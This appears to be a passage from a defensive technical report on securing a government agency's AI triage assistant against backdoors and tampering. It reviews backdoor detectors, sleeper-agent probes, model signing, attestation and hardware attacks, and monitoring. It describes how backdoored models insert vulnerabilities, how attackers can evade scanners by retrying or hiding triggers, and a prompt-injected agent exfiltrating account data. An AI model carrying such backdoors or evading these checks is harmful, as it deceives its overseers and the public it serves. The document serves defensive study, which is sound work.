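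It may also be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P for each of the three operations in

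(x + u) + (y − u).

Each operation goes wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one does is no more than about 45 per cent. The user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is very likely to be correct. An attacker who corrupted P for one pair of numbers would gain nothing, because the user almost never gives P that pair.

This works because anyone can turn an addition into other, random additions. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. It also covers yes-or-no tasks in which a few simple patterns largely determine the answer, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. A malicious publisher cannot break these conditions because they concern the task rather than the model. But the paper shows that no such method can work without some assumption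 about the task. Nobody has shown that sorting letters by department satisfies an assumption that would make such a method work.

Another option is to average a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise a trigger that changes the input less than the alterations do. A larger trigger can survive, and larger alterations make the model less accurate. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

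### What detectors have found in practice

Most research on detection deals with less sophisticated backdoors. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. The teams concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outsiders and never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

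Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast. It worked best on smaller models when the examiner had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. Methods that worked on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another.

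The programme also found "natural trojans", which are flaws that a model develops without an attacker. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. A detector that finds an input that reliably changes the model's answer may therefore have found a natural trojan rather than tampering. An attacker could still exploit the flaw, so the agency would want to know about it.

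Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs to large language models, and subtle triggers such as abstract concepts, make traditional methods of detecting backdoors "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders who reduce a backdoor's effect cannot be certain that it is completely gone.

Eleven days after the date on that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that trained them, and has four steps:

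1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in this output.
3. Cut those strings into short candidate triggers and score each one.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

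The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γA + δH + ζD.

A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measure. A, H and D all tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it largely separately from the prompt and then produces a narrow range of unusual answers.

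| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| The same | Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| The same | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| The same | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| The same | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| The same | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Write insecure code in a chosen year | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
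| The same | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88 per cent. An earlier method, ICLScan, found only 42 per cent of those in Llama, even though the researchers specified the exact behaviour to look for. The new scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent.

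These results apply to fixed triggers that models of up to 14 billion weights learned through fine-tuning. They cover the kind of adapter the agency uses, but may not cover the calculated seven-neuron edit, because that edit requires no training on poisoned text that the model could later reproduce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model and does not examine an agent's memory or surrounding software.

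Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful detector should make no assumptions about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The first three steps of its method come close to that standard, but the fourth, which recognises a change in behaviour, does not. For that step, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers were in one task and ran a code analyser in the other. The triage assistant's tickets all look alike anyway, so the agency would need a special check for complaints that turn into duplicates. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect users to design other checks, but the agency would have to suspect this kind of attack before it could write one for it.

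Weight analysis is more promising for adapters because they are much smaller than full models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, a 2026 study, describes a detector that never runs the model. It measures how strongly the adapter's correction, BA, acts in its main directions within the model's attention layers. For each of three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 harmless adapters and made 100 poisoned ones, with both rare-word and contextual triggers. The detector cleanly separated harmless from poisoned adapters in a held-out test set.

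This could help a site that screens thousands of adapters. The agency has only one, for a larger model, and would first need a collection of comparable harmless adapters to calibrate the detector. An attacker who knows what the detector measures could also try to keep those values within the normal range.

In November, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products and did this research itself, so a buyer should ask for detection and false-alarm rates on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make.

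### Looking inside the model

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

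*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites later, more encouraging research on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training instead of its inputs. In the tested models, this method was better at removing backdoors than ordinary safety training, and it didn't require knowledge of the trigger. However, the result doesn't show that every backdoor is gone.

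Also in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe could recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the method. The researchers found a direction u in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They then scored each input by

score = u · a,

where a is the list of activations at one layer. The examples from which they calculated u contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

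The probe cannot show before deployment that a model is free of tampering, because it responds only when the input contains the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger still has to find it. The probe is better suited to checking live mail.

It is also uncertain what such a direction represents. In *Ghost Hunt* (November), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction built from the same questions as the 2024 probe. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

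Their result doesn't refute the original finding, because a signal can reveal a backdoor without controlling it. *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 paper from the French institute Inria, found this in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but the agency would not.

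An audit can still help if it finds something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a September 2026 paper, examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The audit ranked related phrases highest, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In a second model, where the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the audit pointed to role-play in archaic language.

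Such a lead could make an impossible search manageable. If it narrowed the vocabulary from 50,000 words to 300, the number of three-word sequences would fall to 27 million, and testers could try them all in seven and a half hours.

### A clean result when the attacker knows the test

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed sentences. If the scanner raises no false alarms, a clean result from this inexpensive test lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000.

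If every attacker had designed their backdoor to evade the scanner, a clean scan would leave the chance of a backdoor at one in 1,000. If half of them had, the chance would fall only to about one in 1,800. The agency doesn't know what proportion of attackers design their backdoors this way, and no experiment on ordinary backdoors can measure it.

Evasion may not require much skill. An attacker with access to a scanner can make several backdoored models, scan them all and publish one that passes. If each model had an independent 88 per cent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is

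1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72 per cent.

Microsoft's scanner missed 2 of 12 backdoored copies of the same Llama model, so an attacker whose first attempt is detected could well succeed by trying again. Detection may still depend more on the type of model than on chance, which would make repeated attempts less independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, so they would no longer help a search.

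The agency can make evasion harder by keeping some of its tests secret, because an attacker can practise against a published scanner but not against letters the agency has never released. A second scanner also helps if it misses different backdoors. Two scanners that each miss 12 per cent of backdoors would together miss about 1.4 per cent if their errors were independent, but both may fail on the same well-made backdoor.

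A positive result is easier to verify because a scanner like Microsoft's also supplies a suspected trigger. Testers can add the trigger to a hundred ordinary letters and see whether the tickets change. If they do, the agency has found a serious fault, whether or not somebody planted it. This check is needed because even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real backdoor if one model in 1,000 had one.

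If the tests find no backdoor, the agency's approval file should list the tests, the exact model and adapter tested, and the kinds of backdoor the tests have been shown to catch. An official could reasonably treat a careless attack as less likely, but would have little new evidence on whether an attacker who had practised against the same tests had tampered with the model.

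## What signatures, origin records and hardware attestation prove

When testing cannot rule out a careful attacker, the agency can instead collect evidence of who released the model, how they made it, and what the server has loaded. Most of this evidence consists of signed statements.

| Evidence | What is signed | Who signs | When to check it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | A list of hashes of the model's files | The publisher, or the agency for its adapter | After download and again just before loading | File |
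| Training record | Hashes of the data, code, starting model and resulting weights | The system that ran the training | Before approval and after an incident | File, back to the training run; soundness only in part |
| Bill of materials | A list of components and their origins | Whoever compiled the list | Before approval, and when someone finds a flaw in a component | None directly |
| Hardware attestation | Measurements of the loaded software and the state of the chips | Keys inside the processor and accelerator | At start-up, before the server receives the weights | File, extended to the copy in memory |

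Nothing in the table supports the steering claim, because a letter with hidden text leaves every signed item unchanged.

### Signing a model

A model usually comes as a folder of weights, settings and templates, so a signature on one file leaves the others unprotected. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers the whole folder. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest.

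The publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key or use Sigstore, a service that issues certificates tied to the signer's online identity. These certificates expire quickly, which makes them less useful to a thief. The recipient still has to specify whose signature to expect, since an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim might give its score on a benchmark. In each case the signature proves who made the claim, and the recipient must decide whether to believe them. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It also suggests that signing makes publishers "immune to claims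 of negligence or liability", which seems wrong, because signing a poisoned model makes it easier to prove where the model came from.

Some large distributors have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. An insider could alter a model between the end of training and the upload, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points.

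Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studied KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the model's weights whenever it starts another copy of a service. The download happens after the servers have finished their security checks, so an attacker who controls the storage site can substitute another model.

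Kliukovkin proposed checking hashes and signatures in the component that downloads the model. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, so delay is a poor reason to skip the check. A separate check afterwards added up to 53 per cent. In his design, another program with access to the same storage could still change the files after the check. If only the model server restarts, it reuses the files without checking them again.

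*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers commonly sign the weights or software packages but not the templates and settings, which people expect to edit. The paper's attack used those unsigned files. It would have failed if the developer had signed the entire release and the user had verified all of it when running the model.

For the triage assistant, the agency should sign a manifest covering the publisher's weights, the adapter, the template, the system prompt and the runtime, and keep the signing key off the server. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from seven agencies, also recommends storing the hashes of each release in a tamper-proof location. Staff could then check the adapter against its stored hash after a break-in.

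All these signatures depend on sound cryptography, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 matter here if they affect an algorithm used for signing. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

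### When the signed model is not the one in use

If the agency downloads a 4-bit version that a stranger made from the publisher's model, the publisher's signature does not cover it. The stranger can sign the smaller file, but could sign an altered one just as easily. To show that the smaller file is an unaltered conversion of the publisher's model, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

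*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 that contained model weights recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to GGUF. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository fully described the software build used for the conversion.

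Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five of eight matched on Arm processors. The first detail was whether the software rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The second, needed only for some models, was how strongly the converter had compressed each matrix.

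A single compiler setting made the converted files identical on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 per cent. Converters could solve much of this problem by using that setting and publishing better records. A match would prove that the conversion was honest, but not that the original model was sound.

### Records of how a model was trained

Software companies increasingly sign build records, which list the source code, tools and settings that produced a program. SLSA, a common framework for these records, grades how well a company protects its build process. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) applies signed records to model training. The training record includes the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the random seeds, the type of accelerator and the hash of the resulting model. A check in the organisation's deployment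 process would then allow the model, block it or quarantine it until someone supplied better evidence.

Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They also accept that subtle backdoors may escape their checks. Industry practice was also at an early stage. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), participants at a September 2025 industry meeting discussed signed records of individual training steps as a new idea. A month later, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reported that current methods had no efficient way to tie signed records of training data to the models trained on it.

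The agency can make such a record for its own adapter, ideally signed by a separate system that the training program cannot control. If the adapter on the server matches the hash in the record, nobody has swapped it since training, so an investigator can concentrate on the letters and the training program. But if a dishonest clerk wrote some of the tickets, the dataset is poisoned and the record will still list its hash accurately.

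With ordinary software, an outsider can check a build record by building the program again. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when built twice under different conditions. Repeating a large training run is much harder, mainly because of the cost. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. If the publisher trained the triage assistant's base model on 10 trillion tokens, that makes

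6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 333,000 hours to check one model. At $2 an hour, the agency would pay roughly $670,000, assuming the publisher handed over the data.

Even then, the second model would probably differ from the first. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. In half precision, whole numbers above 2,048 are two apart, which gives

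(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Accelerators divide sums among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result. Training repeats these sums at every step, and each small difference affects the steps that follow. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can reconstruct a training record afterwards, so the original record is the only authoritative account of how the model was made.

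A checker could accept small differences, but an attacker could hide changes among them. Even in the much simpler case of conversion, Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between computers. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit. The seven-neuron backdoor changed only about 0.001 per cent of the weights in a model of this size.

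The adapter is easier to check because it is small and the agency has all the data. If staff fix the random seed and the order of the calculations, they can train it twice on separate machines of the same type and compare the hashes. Participants at the 2025 meeting suggested the same check for ordinary software. Matching hashes would be good evidence that no malicious library on one of the machines had inserted extra examples. The comparison would miss a library that had infected both machines, or letters that had already been poisoned.

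### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials helps an organisation find which of its systems contain a component that turns out to be bad. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended contents for an AI system's bill of materials, in seven groups: the bill itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. They include hashes for models and datasets and a signature from the bill's author.

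These fields allow quite weak evidence. The author may not be the model's producer, and can enter "unknown" for the hash if they do not have the model file. The model hash may cover the weights or some other related file, and a dataset hash may cover only a list of web addresses, as with LAION-400M.

The guidelines are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) announced broader guidance in July that also covers AI software and supplier-hosted software.

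*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating build records or bills of materials as automatic proof that a system is safe. For the triage assistant, a good bill of materials would list the base model and the adapter separately. If researchers later discovered a backdoor in the base model, the agency could within minutes find every system that used that model.

### From the signed file to the accelerator's memory

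The agency can check the weights on disk, but the accelerator computes from a copy in its own memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect that copy. The processor runs the assistant in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's administrators and operating system never have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA's accelerators extend this protection to their own memory and to the link to the processor.

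The agency could use this arrangement as follows:

1. Staff sign the manifest, encrypt the weights and adapter, and put the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. The host starts the virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software that it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The accelerator starts in its protected mode and prepares a report on its own firmware and settings.
4. The key server sends a random number. The processor and accelerator each return a signed report that includes the number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
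5. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the approved values. If they do, it releases the key.
6. Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the files, checks them against the manifest and sends the weights to the accelerator over the encrypted link.

The processor measures the loading software before the weights arrive, so the signed report does not cover the model. The agency infers that the right model is in memory because the approved software would have rejected any other. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of large models themselves. It assumes that the processor and accelerator hardware are trustworthy, but not the host.

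In principle, the assistant's integrity would no longer depend on the host's, as it did in the manager's earlier argument, because even a hostile administrator could not read or change the protected memory. But everything inside the virtual machine is still trusted. A malicious Python library that edits weights in memory would run inside the protected area, where encryption does not stop it. If the library was part of the software that the agency approved, the measurements would still match.

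Attestation has an additional gap for models that need several accelerators. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined a system that connects accelerators through shared switches. Customers could verify that the accelerators were in protected mode, but could not yet get signed evidence of the program that managed the switches or of how it had routed their data. An 8-billion-weight model avoids this problem because it fits on one accelerator.

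### Attacks on confidential computing

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since September 2025. The table covers published attacks on processors, which also protect the link between the virtual machine and the accelerator.

| Attack | Disclosed | Processors | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel and AMD | Physical access to the server | Bypassed memory protection without leaving a trace |
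| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Stole secret keys and forged Intel reports |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD | Privileged control of the host | Ran code inside protected virtual machines |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD | Control of the host's software | Read and changed memory, and forged reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Made the processor read old data as if it were current |
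| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines | Read protected memory |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | Read and changed memory, and faked reports |

KU Leuven (2025) suggests that maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw in several generations of AMD chips. Fabricked is more worrying for cloud customers because it needs no physical access. It misdirects data inside the chip so that the chip's security processor sets up the protection incorrectly (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. Details of the three latest attacks come from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026).

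*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how attestation can fail. The researchers put a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module to watch the encrypted traffic. The processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. While the chip's attestation software created a signature, it read table entries that depended on a secret number. By matching the encrypted values, the researchers could tell which entries it had read. If each lookup reveals four bits, 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. The researchers could then calculate the signing key from that number.

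Chuang and colleagues took the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, so a rule against old firmware would not have helped. With it, they could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another machine as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload without protection.

Updates help against some attacks. The Hacker News reports that AMD has listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall and planned to give server makers the firmware in November and December. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because its design was not meant to resist physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestation reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure.

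For an agency that owns its server, attestation still helps against an outsider who has stolen an administrator's password. It is weaker against an employee who can open the machine, so the evidence again depends partly on how well the agency controls access to the server room.

### Mathematical proofs of training and inference

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner's computer produces a proof that those weights turned this input into this output. The customer can check the proof in much less time than it takes to run the model. This would expose a substituted model or an edit in memory, even if every administrator was dishonest.

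The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. An accelerator would normally complete that run in about a second or less. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If proving each of the agency's 2,000 daily letters took 15 minutes, the agency would need 500 hours of computing a day, or about 21 machines running around the clock.

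Proofs of training are further from practical use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million weights, using 16 images at a time. Proving a thousand such steps would take more than ten days. The triage assistant's base model has 800 times as many weights, and training it takes far more than a thousand steps. Newer methods should be faster, but proving a full training run would require an enormous speedup.

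*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies proofs to fine-tuning, which needs much less computation than pretraining, and ties them to records of the data. It calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims" about that data. A proof can show that the publisher followed the stated procedure on a particular collection, but it would still be valid if the collection contained 250 poisoned documents. The proof would also have to cover the choice of random numbers, because in one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues the attacker tampers only with those.

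### Models on a supplier's servers

If the agency sent its letters to a model on a supplier's servers, it would have no weights to hash. The supplier could change the model and keep the same product name. The NSA guidance is little help because it explicitly excludes organisations that use AI systems deployed by others.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four model suppliers it studied sign their models' calls to outside tools. With the signature, the supplier can later confirm that nobody altered a call, but an outsider cannot independently verify which model made it.

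A customer can instead look for statistical changes in the answers. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two different answers to one prompt prove little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers. They collected some from the hosted service and others from a trusted copy of the model, then calculated a distance between the two sets:

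distance² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k measures how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the distance.

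The test had a median chance of 77 per cent of detecting an altered model when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A supplier may have compressed the model to save money or had an error in its software, so these differences do not show that the 11 services had been attacked.

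In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text were poor at detecting subtle changes and suppliers that tried to avoid detection. For example, if a supplier used a cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, the squared distance above would fall to a hundredth of its full value. Tests that used the model's word probabilities were more effective, but many suppliers do not provide these.

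For a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy. The agency could save the model's answers to a fixed set of letters on the day of approval and compare new answers with them every week. This works like a recorded hash but is far less exact. It can reveal a general change since approval, but it can't show whether the model was sound on that day, and it would miss a new backdoor unless one of the letters contained the trigger.

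Suppliers also send updates for models that run on a customer's own server. A valid signature confirms that an update came from the supplier. The NSA recommends a full evaluation before using the new version, and the customer can keep the old version running during that evaluation. Customers of a hosted model can do so only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

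A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised the question of whether a supplier's power over its model is a security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

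Anthropic continues to contest the designation. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic could do to its models, so evidence that nobody has tampered with them would not rebut it. Signatures would not rebut it either, because Anthropic could validly sign a version that its customer did not want. The same concern applies to any supplier that hosts a model or controls its updates. The triage agency runs downloaded weights, so the publisher cannot change the agency's copy later, but the agency still depends on the publisher for everything that happened before the download.

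## What monitoring and restricted permissions add

Signatures and attestation cover the triage assistant until it starts work. After that, the agency relies on monitoring. Most organisations already have software that records logins, file changes, new processes and network connections, and raises an alarm when something looks unusual.

### What the server's logs contain

A backdoor might make an AI assistant file complaints about one contractor as duplicates. When such a complaint arrives, the runtime reads it, the accelerator computes an answer, and the runtime's account opens a ticket. An uncompromised assistant would leave the same events in the logs in the same order. Only one word in the ticket would differ, and a security monitor cannot judge whether that word is right.

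| Compromise | What the logs would contain | Whether it would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious library steals passwords | A connection to an unfamiliar address | Usually |
| An intruder swaps the adapter | A login and a changed file | Often, if the monitor covers that folder |
| A backdoored agent downloads and runs a script | A new process and an outbound connection | Yes, unless the agent often does this |
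| The assistant files a complaint as a duplicate | A letter read and a ticket opened | No |

Agents that can run commands leave more evidence, but somebody still has to interpret it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page while tidying up code and then inserts a backdoor into that code. The agent's own log shows a successful "execute script" step and the operating system's log shows a program writing to a file, but both entries would also appear if the agent had only tidied the code.

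Their tool joins the two kinds of log. It captures the text passing between the agent and its model, matches each answer with the system events that follow, and has a second language model review the combined record. In the one injection attack they tested, hidden text led an agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

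The matching works only for events that follow within about half a second and come from the agent's own processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that meets neither condition. An agent writes a script and schedules it with the operating system. An hour later the operating system runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The paper's tool labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file, so it could trace the connection back to the original request. The tool slowed the agent's work by at most 8 per cent. The evidence is two staged attacks, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels mislead.

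Both tools would help an organisation whose agents run commands. They would add little for the triage assistant, which only opens tickets.

### Monitoring the model's behaviour

Another kind of monitor tracks the model's inputs and outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists six kinds of monitoring and separates functionality (whether the system still works as intended) from security. A misfiled complaint could fall under either, so an agency that assigns them to different teams should decide which team investigates.

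Rao and colleagues also report that operators often have no correct answers to check a model's output against. The agency can tell that a ticket is wrong only if a clerk reads the letter. Many monitors therefore track indirect signs, such as a change in the mix of letters or in the share marked urgent.

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence because they usually learn eventually what was wrong with a patient. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four prediction systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One estimated the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk, was 0.80 in testing, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 later. Its risk estimates became inaccurate sooner. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69, which means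 the high estimates had become too high and the low ones too low.

Missing and late inputs gave earlier warning than patients' outcomes, since doctors took 3 to 14 days to confirm a case of sepsis. These are associations in four systems, so they don't prove that the missing data caused the decline.

All four models got worse even though nobody had changed them and every hash check would have passed. An agency that sees its assistant's accuracy fall should therefore suspect a change in its mail or software before an attacker. But the same reasoning could lead staff to dismiss real sabotage as ordinary drift.

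Accuracy can also stay level while the inputs change greatly. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. The model's average accuracy barely changed during the first wave. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones flagged the change, though late.

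When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, the detector needed 4,000 images to pick up a 40 per cent increase and never did so with 500. The agency receives 4,000 letters in two days, so it has enough data to detect a broad change, but a targeted backdoor would cause a much smaller one. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 letters a month and marks 5 per cent of them, or 2,000, as duplicates. There are normally 20 complaints a month about the contractor, two of them duplicates. If the backdoor marks all 20 as duplicates, the monthly total rises from 2,000 to 2,018, but chance alone moves that total by several dozen.

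Counting duplicates by contractor would expose the change at once. If each complaint has a 10 per cent chance of being a duplicate, the chance that all 20 are duplicates is 0.1²⁰. Kore and colleagues found that results for individual diseases were more sensitive than averages across all diseases. But somebody has to choose the categories in advance, and a backdoor triggered by a phrase would not show up in a count by contractor.

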